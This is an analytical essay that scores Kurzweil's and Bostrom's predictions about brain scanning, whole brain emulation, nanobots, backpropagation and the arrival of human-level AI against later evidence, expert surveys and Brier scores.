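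| Work | Year | Neurons | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of a roundworm's whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | Measured |
| Map of a fruit fly's whole brain | 2024 | About 139,000 | Measured |
| Map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex | 2024 | About 16,000 | Measured |
| Map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | Roughly 100,000 | Measured |
| IBM's simulation of simplified neurons | 2012 | 530 billion | General rules |
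| Blue Brain's simulation of rat cortex | 2015 | 31,000 | Mostly inferred |
| Simulation of a fruit fly's brain | 2024 | Over 125,000 | Measured |
| Simulation of a whole mouse cortex, on Japan's Fugaku | 2025 | Nearly 10 million | Mostly inferred |

Going from the worm to the fly took 38 years and multiplied the neuron count by 460, which means it doubled every 4.3 years on average. The recent pace was faster, because most of the work on the fly came in the last decade. But even if the count had started doubling every year in 2024, maps would not reach 86 billion neurons until about 2043.

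The fly offers the best support for Kurzweil's third step. Soon after the map was made, researchers used it to build a model in which every neuron follows the same simple response rule. By stimulating the model's taste neurons, they correctly predicted many of the neurons that take part in feeding. But the model doesn't learn, and it leaves out hormones and most of the differences between cells.

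The worm is evidence against him. The wiring of its 302 neurons has been public since 1986, but in 2014 Bostrom pointed out that nobody yet knew how strong the connections were, or which ones excite and which inhibit. He thought a moderately sized project might now find out. In 2023 a team at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The wiring map predicted the responses poorly, partly because neurons also release signalling chemicals outside their synapses. Nobody has made a full working copy of the worm in the forty years since the map was published.

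### The Blue Brain date

In 2010 Kurzweil reported that the Blue Brain Project expected to simulate the whole human neocortex by 2018. He thought a simulation of the full brain would take until about 2029.

The project's leaders announced their first simulated column in 2007, within the two to three years that Bostrom had reported as their aim. Three years before the 2018 deadline, they published a detailed simulation of 31,000 neurons. The human neocortex has about 16 billion, half a million times as many. The project ended in December 2024, having modelled about 4 million neurons of rat cortex. It *missed* its 2018 deadline, but this doesn't count against Kurzweil, who was reporting someone else's plan.

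His own date is *not yet due*. The mouse simulation on Fugaku is about 8,600 times smaller than a human brain, so its size would have to double about every four months to reach human scale by the end of 2029.

Under a careless criterion, he would have scored a success in 2012, when IBM ran a simulation with six times as many neurons as a human brain, about 1,500 times slower than real time. But its neurons were very simple, and their connections did not come from a scan of an individual brain. The audit therefore requires that a simulation's wiring be measured from a brain or that its behaviour match a brain's. Under that rule, the fly model counts as a partial simulation of a fly, while IBM's much larger model is only a test of the computer.

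### Nanobots

Kurzweil expected nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller, to replace scanners outside the skull. Billions of nanobots would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its activity at close range. He wrote in 2005 that the technology would be viable "by the 2020s", which under the audit's rule for deadlines means the end of 2029. In his scenario for 2030, nanobots beside the nerves from the sense organs would replace incoming signals with virtual reality.

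Medicine does use nanotechnology. People have received billions of doses of vaccines that carry genetic material in fatty particles about 100 nanometres wide. The particles serve as packaging and have no sensors, computer or motor. Researchers have also folded DNA into tiny containers that open when they reach a tumour, and have tested them in mice.

The nearest thing to Kurzweil's idea is a 2025 experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached cell-sized electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into mice. The cells carried the devices through the blood into an inflamed part of the brain, where the researchers powered them with infrared light to stimulate nearby neurons. The devices can't steer themselves, record from particular neurons or send back a scan. Brain implants for people still require an operation to place the electrodes.

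Both nanobot claims are *not yet due*, and both will almost certainly be missed. In his 2024 sequel, Kurzweil still expects nanobots to connect brains to computers in the 2030s. The delay weakens his argument about software, which relied on scans from inside the brain for the finest detail.

### Bostrom on whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain without anyone having to understand how it thinks. In *Paths to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of his 2014 book, Bostrom describes scanning a preserved brain slice by slice, using software to turn the images into a model of its neurons, and running the model on a powerful computer. He says this would take a great deal of engineering but no theoretical breakthrough.

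He reports an assessment that the prerequisites for emulation "might be available around mid-century", with a large margin of uncertainty. He also says that emulation will not succeed in the near future, "within the next fifteen years, say", because several of the technologies it depends on did not exist.

The fifteen-year statement runs to July 2029, so it is *not yet due*, but it looks likely to hold. The tally excludes it because it is trivial by the audit's no-change test. It was still useful to a reader choosing between the two authors, since Kurzweil dates a full simulation of the brain to the same year.

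The mid-century statement is too hedged to be proved wrong. Bostrom took it from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap with more definite dates. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing an emulation would need at different levels of detail, then extended separate price trends for ordinary computers and supercomputers to find when $1 million would buy that much.

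| What the emulation includes | FLOPS needed | Date, ordinary computers | Date, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

Most experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop thought an emulation would need one of these three levels. A $1 billion budget would bring the dates forward by 19 years on the ordinary trend and 11 on the supercomputer trend, to 2049 and 2022 for the middle row. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the middle level is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier.

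Processing power is roughly on course. At the average price of AI chips at the end of 2025, $1 million bought about 8.8 × 10¹⁶ 16-bit operations per second. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1 million will buy 10¹⁸ around 2032, between the two dates in the top row, and $1 billion will buy 10²² around 2037. Simulations often need 32-bit numbers, which Nvidia's H100 chip handles about 15 times more slowly, and using them would delay both dates by six or seven years. The memory forecast was less accurate. By 2019, $1 million was forecast to buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for the simplest of these levels, but that much working memory then cost more than $20 million.

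All these dates are about computers, which Sandberg and Bostrom said were the easiest part to forecast. They said progress in handling tissue, scanning large volumes and reading a neuron's properties from an image was the hardest to predict, because few people worked on these problems and no large market paid for solutions.

Scanning is still much too slow for a whole human brain. In the mouse project, five electron microscopes ran day and night for about six months to photograph one cubic millimetre. A mouse's brain is about 500 times that size and a human's about 1.3 million times, so the same microscopes would need 250 years for a mouse brain and 650,000 years for a human one. Faster microscopes will cut these times, but at the project's speed, scanning a human brain in ten years would take about 325,000 machines. The roadmap roughly predicted the amount of data. The mouse images fill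 about 1.6 petabytes, which scales up to 2 × 10²¹ bytes for a human brain, twice the roadmap's figure.

Human brain emulation before mid-century is *not yet due*. I think it unlikely without large help from AI, and experts were already divided when Bostrom wrote. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of his second chapter, reports a survey on which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. None of the most-cited AI researchers who replied chose emulation, while 46 percent of respondents at conferences on general AI did. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, called the project "far outside current capabilities" and has put even odds on its success by 2064.

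Bostrom also expected emulation to give more warning than other routes, as researchers worked up from worms to bees, mice, monkeys and people. So far that looks right, since nobody has finished emulating a worm.

### Backpropagation

The units of an artificial neural network are arranged in layers, and each passes its result up to the next. Training means finding good weights, as engineers call the strengths of the connections. Backpropagation does this in four steps:

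1. Run an example through the network and compare the output with the right answer.
2. Calculate how much a small change in each output would reduce the error.
3. Work backwards, layer by layer, to find each unit's share of the error.
4. Change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat with new examples.

The third step uses the chain rule of calculus. If δⱼ is the error signal for unit *j*, then

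δⱼ = *f*′(*a*ⱼ) × Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ δₖ

Here *a*ⱼ is the unit's total input, *f*′ is how steeply its output rises with that input, and *w*ⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit *k* in the next layer. The weight of the connection from unit *i* to unit *j* changes in proportion to the signal from *i* times δⱼ.

In his 1998 article, Bostrom wrote that the method worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose dramatically with size. He added that it needs a precise error for every output, which real situations rarely provide. He thought Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, might scale better.

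He had good reasons at the time. The units commonly used then had a slope of at most ¼, so an error signal could shrink to a millionth of its size after passing back through ten layers. As a result, the lowest layers barely learned. Researchers later switched to units with a slope of 1 and added shortcuts between layers. Computers were also far too slow. The fastest machine of 1997 would have needed about two million years to complete a modern training run of 10²⁶ operations.

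But backpropagation itself scales very well. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a few forward passes, however many weights there are. A participant in the 2014 reading group pointed out that this can make training faster than with methods that get only one overall score from each trial, by a factor as large as the number of weights. AlexNet had 650,000 neurons in 2012, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 5 million neurons and 175 billion weights in 2020.

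Training on text solved the problem of supplying the errors, because a language model learns by predicting the next word and the text contains the right answer. Nobody has to label the data, so developers could train on much of the internet.

Bostrom's remark has no date, so it is *not scorable*. It was a badly wrong guide to the next twenty years because he mistook a limit of the hardware and the known techniques for a limit of the method. The same article contains a dated claim, which he called "a wild guess", that by 2012 neuroscientists would know the brain's basic principles well enough for engineers to implement them. That prediction is *missed*. In 2012, AlexNet persuaded most computer vision researchers to adopt neural networks, trained with an algorithm that Bostrom had called biologically unrealistic.

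Another part of his reasoning has held up better. He cited an experiment in which surgeons rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, and that area became sensitive to visual features. He inferred that the cortex is largely a general-purpose learner with little built-in knowledge, so an artificial cortex might not need much built in either. Developers now use much the same network design for text, images and sound.

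### What the books expected of neural networks

By 2014 Bostrom was more positive about neural networks. He credits backpropagation with reviving them and says they "continue to be an important approach in machine learning". But he says he does not mean to raise them above other techniques, and he lists decision trees and several other classification methods beside them. AlexNet was then two years old. He gives no date, so his remarks are *not scorable*, but a reader of that chapter would not have guessed that one family of methods was about to dominate the field.

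A passage in his second chapter fits events much better. He says that a mixture of brain-inspired and purely artificial methods might "cross the finishing line" before anyone fully understood the brain, and that the resulting system need not resemble a brain. He compares machine intelligence with flight, which people achieved without flapping wings, and with fire, which they first mastered by copying nature, but he declines to say which comparison will hold.

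In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made the bolder prediction that by 2019 most of the world's computing would go to massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines and mutates them at random, and discards the worst in each generation.

The audit scores neural networks and genetic algorithms separately, since either could have succeeded alone. Neural networks probably did not account for most computing in 2019. They probably do now, because AI chips do so much of the world's arithmetic, though nobody measures the share directly. The neural network prediction is therefore *late* by about five years, but it is still one of Kurzweil's better forecasts, made when many AI researchers regarded neural networks as a sideline. The claim about genetic algorithms is *missed*. Engineers use them for some design problems,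 but Bostrom explains that they struggle because the search space is usually vast, and the search makes little progress if solutions are encoded poorly. Backpropagation calculates which way to adjust every weight, while a genetic algorithm uses only information about which candidates did better.

### Why a wrong route can still lead to the right date

Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI could prove right even if his reasoning is wrong, because other people can reach the goal by a method he did not rely on. Similarly, someone in 1890 could have correctly predicted an aeroplane by 1903 while wrongly expecting engineers to build it by copying the muscles of a bird's wing.

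The failure of his route still matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the date beforehand. Let *r* be the chance that the brain route succeeds by 2029, and *q* the chance that another route does if the brain route fails. The chance of success by 2029 is then

*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*

With *r* at 60 percent and *q* at 20 percent, the total is 68 percent. Once it is clear that brain scanning will not be ready in time, *r* falls to nearly zero and the total to about 20 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but the drop is large whenever an argument depends mostly on one route.

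Progress in language models has kept the 2029 date plausible and raises *q*. Kurzweil deserves part of the credit, because he expected cheap computing to make previously impractical methods practical, as happened with backpropagation. But he had no argument that larger networks trained on text would reach human level in any particular year. He based his schedule for the software on the supposed yearly doubling of knowledge about the brain.

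AI has also helped scientists map brains. The teams that mapped the fly's brain and the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex used neural networks, trained by backpropagation, to trace the fibres through millions of images, and people then corrected the mistakes. Kurzweil expected brain maps to teach engineers how to build AI, but so far AI has helped brain mapping more than the maps have helped AI.

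## Scoring forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive

The main forecasts of human-level AI in Kurzweil's and Bostrom's books are *not yet due*. Kurzweil's date is 2029, and the experts in the survey that Bostrom reports gave even odds of HLMI by 2040. The same experts gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2022, and it did not arrive by then. An auditor can still work out how each forecast will score under each possible outcome, and compare what the forecasters expected with what machines do now. By late 2026 no machine met the survey's definition of HLMI, but several prominent researchers expected human-level AI before 2030.

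### The dates and the reasoning behind them

Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and nobody has yet run the test under the rules of his bet with Kapor. His 2045 date for the singularity rests on a hardware calculation that AI Impacts reconstructed. In it, the computing power added each year matches that of all living human brains (10²⁶ cps) in the early 2030s and is a billion times greater (10³⁵ cps) in the mid-2040s. Kurzweil adds that machines calculate more accurately than brains and can run at full capacity all the time. This point is weak because people have advantages too, so it doesn't show that machines are better overall. The choice of threshold matters more. AI Impacts suggests that a billion times human capacity might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened. If the yearly additions of AI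 computing keep growing 2.5-fold a year, as they have since 2024, they will reach 10²⁶ cps around 2034 and 10³⁵ cps about 23 years later, around 2057.

In a 1998 article, Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive "within the first third of the next century", a period that ends in the spring of 2034. He combined his forecasts for supercomputers with the expectation that neuroscience would supply the software in time. By 2014 he had stopped giving a date of his own.

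For *Our Final Invention*, Barrat and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel polled attendees of AGI-11, a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human abilities. Of the 60 who replied, a little over 40 percent expected AGI by 2030, and nearly 90 percent expected it by 2100. People who attend such a conference probably expect AGI sooner than most AI researchers do.

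The best-known sceptical reply to Kurzweil is *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They argued that the law of accelerating returns only describes past progress, which isn't guaranteed to continue. They also thought faster computers would not be enough, because human-level software requires a scientific understanding of how people think, which doesn't grow exponentially. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

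Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that many scientific laws describe the combined effect of events nobody can predict one by one. The pressure of a gas is predictable, for example, although nobody can follow its molecules. To show that software improves too, he cited a benchmark optimisation problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The example is impressive, but engineers could state that problem exactly and measure every improvement, whereas nobody knew how to state the problem Allen and Greaves were writing about.

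| Forecast | Made | What arrives | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's article | 1998 | Superhuman AI | By early 2034 | 36 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | 24 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | 40 |
| Barrat's poll | 2011 | AGI | Over 40% by 2030 | 19 |
| Allen and Greaves | 2011 | The singularity | Not this century | 89 |
| Survey in *Superintelligence* | 2012–13 | HLMI | 50% by 2040 | 27 |

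Every forecast in the table is *not yet due*.

### The survey in *Superintelligence*

Müller and Bostrom (2016) give the survey's full results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they emailed four groups of experts and asked by what year the experts saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), assuming no major disruption to science. Müller and Bostrom coined the term because experts tend to object to talk of a "human level", but Bostrom's book changed "high-level" to "human-level".

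| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two conferences on general AI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The general-AI conferences supplied 42 percent of the replies and strongly influenced the combined median of 2040. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. The funder Coefficient Giving reviewed the surveys of this period and found that most had polled enthusiasts for human-level AI, people who weren't AI scientists, or groups that weren't chosen by an objective rule. The only exception was the poll of the most cited authors, and just 29 of them replied.

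Bostrom thought the combined answers gave too little weight to late dates, and part of the reason is how he and Müller calculated the medians. Respondents could tick "never" instead of naming a year, and 28 of the 170 did so for the 90 percent question. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out. Counting them as later than any year would have moved the median to about the 60th percentile of the years named, which is after 2075.

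### Scoring a forecast before it is due

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

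To score the survey on Kurzweil's year, the auditor needs its probability of human-level AI by the end of 2029. A straight line from 10 percent in 2022 to 50 percent in 2040 gives 19 percent by 2026 and 26 percent by 2029. Kurzweil names a year without a probability, so the table uses 90 percent to represent a reader who is nearly sure of his date.

| Forecast of HLMI by the end of 2029 | Probability | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't |
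|---|---|---|---|
| Confident reader of Kurzweil | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Survey, all groups | 26% | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Survey, most cited authors | 18% | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The better forecast is the one closer to the true chance. If the true chance is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* can expect a score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second part is the same for everyone, so only the distance between *p* and *q* matters. The midpoint between the survey's 26 percent and the confident reader's 90 percent is 58 percent. Anyone who thinks HLMI by 2029 is more than 58 percent likely should expect the confident reader to score better than the survey.

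Scoring a forecast at a single year is crude because it treats an arrival in 2030 the same as one in 2090. A fuller method scores the forecast probability that HLMI has arrived by the end of each year, then adds up the Brier scores. Someone who is certain of one date receives a one-point penalty for every year between that date and the actual arrival. The totals below cover 2022 to 2075, with probabilities interpolated linearly between the survey's three dates.

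| HLMI arrives in | Survey's total | Total for a certain 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 8 | 0 |
| 2035 | 6 | 6 |
| 2045 | 6 | 16 |
| 2060 | 10 | 31 |

Kurzweil's date scores better if HLMI arrives before about 2035, and the survey scores better if it arrives later. The survey can't score very well in any row, because it spreads its chances over more than fifty years. Bostrom's disagreement with the survey makes little difference by comparison. Lowering the chance of HLMI by 2075 from 90 to 80 percent would change his score from 0.01 to 0.04 if HLMI arrived by then, and from 0.81 to 0.64 if it didn't.

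Scores for the years up to 2025 don't help in choosing between the forecasters. The survey's 10 percent forecast for 2022 received a penalty of only 0.01, and a forecast that HLMI will never arrive scores perfectly until it does. The survey's curve also makes a sudden arrival unlikely. If HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the curve implies only about an 8 percent chance that it will arrive in the following three years.

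Forecasts of nearer events can be scored sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent. In November 2026 mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list. This settled the question fourteen years before the deadline, and the optimists score 0.04 and the doubters 0.49.

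### How close machines are to the definition

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom later wrote that it might have been better to specify what "most" meant, and whether they had in mind most professions or the professions that most working people do. The audit counts occupations, so HLMI arrives when AI systems can do the work of more than half of the 867 occupations in the US government's classification at least as well as the typical worker in each. Physical jobs count because the definition doesn't exclude them. A defender of an early date could limit "professions" to office work, which would make the threshold much easier to meet.

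The most direct evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that people were paid to do. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

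A second freelancer as skilled as the first should match or beat the original work at least half the time, so 41.3 percent is not far from parity on this kind of project. But freelance projects have a written brief and a finished product, while most jobs also involve colleagues, changing priorities and responsibilities that last for months. The index also leaves out all manual work.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. A typical researcher presumably finishes most tasks of that length, so the agents don't yet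 meet the definition of human-level AI, even in a field where companies use them heavily.

HLMI has therefore not arrived, but the recent pace is much faster than the survey's curve suggests. Several current forecasts reflect this:

- **Shane Legg**, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance in November 2026 that "Minimal AGI" will arrive before 2028, according to Digg. He means a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do.
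- **Hassabis** expects AGI within two to three years, *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026. His standard is higher, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.
- **Ege Erdil**, a researcher who debated the question on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation is 2040.

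None of these is quite a forecast of HLMI, because Legg and Hassabis are talking about thinking and Erdil about much more than a typical worker's abilities. Legg and Hassabis also lead a company that sells AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked eighteen months of forecasts and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it even more. These results are a reason to take the early dates seriously, though eighteen months of AI benchmarks can't show how long robots will take to learn a plumber's job.

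### How the experts' median has moved

AI Impacts has the best series for tracking expert opinion, having asked AI researchers nearly the same questions three times. Its definition of HLMI is stricter than Bostrom's, since unaided machines must do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) gives the year by which HLMI had a 50 percent chance of arriving as 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts later gives the 2022 figure as 2060.

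For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts emailed people who had published at six leading venues and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. The combined forecast gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey, which was done before ChatGPT came out.

| Survey | Year | What must arrive | 50% date | Years ahead |
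|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | The same | 2059 or 2060 | 37 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | Every non-physical occupation, at the level of a top professional | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

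The wording of the question can matter more than the year of the survey. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their 50 percent date was 2047. It asked others when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their 50 percent date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the two dates ought to be about the same. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording and had no worked-out timeline.

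*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the newest large expert panel, surveyed from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as an AI system on the market that outperforms 90 percent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, while superforecasters expected it in 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 percent by the 50 percent chance implied by their median date gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

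The panel had not previously published a date for this question, so nobody can yet tell whether its median is moving. It did repeat a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, which panelists rated on a ten-point scale of technological importance, where an 8 is a technology comparable to electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

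One of the panel's short-term forecasts already looks too low. METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of the longest software tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the panel had finished answering, METR estimated 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

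People who forecast for fun or follow AI closely have shortened their timelines more than the academics have. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median on the forecasting site Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away in 2020. By February 2026 the median was 2033, with a 25 percent chance by 2029, although both dates had moved two years later over the previous year. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group whose median for HLMI was 2030 had been about right on AI benchmarks in 2025 and had underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue. But the group consisted mostly of people who already worked on AI or worried about its risks.

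### Is AI always twenty years away?

Bostrom remarked that forecasters have placed human-level AI about twenty years away since the 1940s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for this pattern in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a time for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. Human-level AI was predicted to be 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 predictions they counted as expert (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 others (39 percent). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had a similar pattern, so Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

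They also tested whether forecasters tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. They instead used a column labelled "expert authority", which recorded how the forecaster reached the prediction. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and two others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was an error, and Armstrong re-sorted the forecasters, this time by occupation.

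| Forecasters | Predict AI in 10 to 25 years | Predict AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The corrected table supports a weaker version of the saying. About half of the predictions by futurists and researchers on general AI fall in this range, but only about a quarter of those by other AI researchers do. The data are also sparse, as Armstrong says.

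Older polls don't fit the saying well. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to reach adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom give the results as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are probably head counts. If so, 18 people chose twenty years or fewer, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose more than fifty. The first two groups were wrong, since the fifty years ended in 2022. At a conference at Dartmouth in 2006, 100 of 123 participants said that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Nine said 25 years or fewer.

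Forecasts can also cluster around twenty years ahead without anyone postponing a date, if new forecasters keep joining and each picks a date about twenty years away. Checking whether dates recede requires following the same person or question over time. Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029 was 27 years away when he made his bet in 2002 and 24 when *The Singularity Is Near* came out, and it is 3 years away now. Legg wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that he was keeping his expected date of 2028. The AI Impacts median was 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023, so it came 21 years closer in seven years.

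Kurzweil has not postponed any of these dates, so his forecast will succeed or fail on a date he chose long ago, unlike those of most forecasters in the database. His consistency isn't evidence that he is right, because a stubborn forecaster would also keep the same date.

### From HLMI to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that machines would "greatly surpass" every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty.

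| Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2012–13 | 10% | 75% |
| General-AI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Most cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 10% | 60% |

The AI Impacts question is slightly different because it covers machines that are "vastly better" than humans at all professions and also counts machines that are vastly cheaper. Even so, the two-year figure was the same after a decade in which the researchers' tools had changed completely. Bostrom thinks superintelligence is more likely to follow quickly than these experts did, but he gives no number, so his view is *not scorable*. The survey's figures are *not yet due* because the forecast period starts only when HLMI arrives.

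Kurzweil allows 16 years between human-level machines in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Linear interpolation between the survey's two answers gives about a 43 percent chance of superintelligence within 16 years of HLMI. Someone who accepted both Kurzweil's 2029 date and that estimate would therefore think superintelligence by 2045 slightly less likely than not.

Both surveys treat HLMI and superintelligence as two stages. In Müller and Bostrom's, machines first match a typical worker in most professions and later far outdo everyone in most of them. In the AI Impacts survey, machines first do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and later do so by a vast margin. Progress has been more uneven. Programs were far better than any human at Go years before they could write a decent essay, and AI has now helped to prove theorems that the best mathematicians could not, while robots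 still struggle with housework. If physical jobs are the last that machines learn to do, machines may already be superhuman in many office professions by the time they meet the definition of HLMI. The two-year figure would then be too low, as Bostrom suspected.

He expects a short step mainly because AI could do the research that improves AI. In 2023 AI Impacts presented 299 researchers with the argument that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and 53 percent gave it at least about an even chance of being broadly right. There is now some direct evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. They now expect AI that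 can replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The most optimistic of them had previously given that a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

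## Which ways of reasoning aged well

The forecasts that held up best either extrapolated one measured quantity over a short period or gave a range of dates. Descriptions of daily life in a future year mostly came true late or not at all, and forecasts that relied on one technical route did worst. Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI is the hardest case to explain, because many serious forecasters now give dates close to it even though most of his detailed claims came true late or failed.

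### The verdicts sorted by reasoning

The table groups the main claims by the argument behind them. A few come from Bostrom's 1998 article and Kurzweil's 1999 book, which are not in the tally but use the same kinds of reasoning.

| Way of reasoning | Claims | Verdicts | Why it held or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short extrapolation of one measured quantity | Kurzweil: brain-scale supercomputer by 2010; $1 trillion a year of spending by 2030. Bostrom: Go | Late by eleven months; on time; early | Errors had little time to build up |
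| Long extrapolation across technologies | Kurzweil: brain-level computing for $1,000; scan resolution; brain data; the singularity | Missed; missed; on time; not yet due | Small errors in the growth rate added up |
| Range between a low and a high estimate | Bostrom, 1998: supercomputers matching two estimates of the brain | Both on time | Actual growth fell inside the range |
| Scenes of daily life | Kurzweil: ten predictions for 2010 | Two on time, four late, four missed | Most needed people to adopt a particular device |
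| One ability implies another | Bostrom: language brings everything else; superintelligence soon follows HLMI | Not scorable | No dates, and abilities arrived separately |
| Polls of experts | The 2012–13 survey in *Superintelligence* | Not yet due | Answers varied with the group polled |
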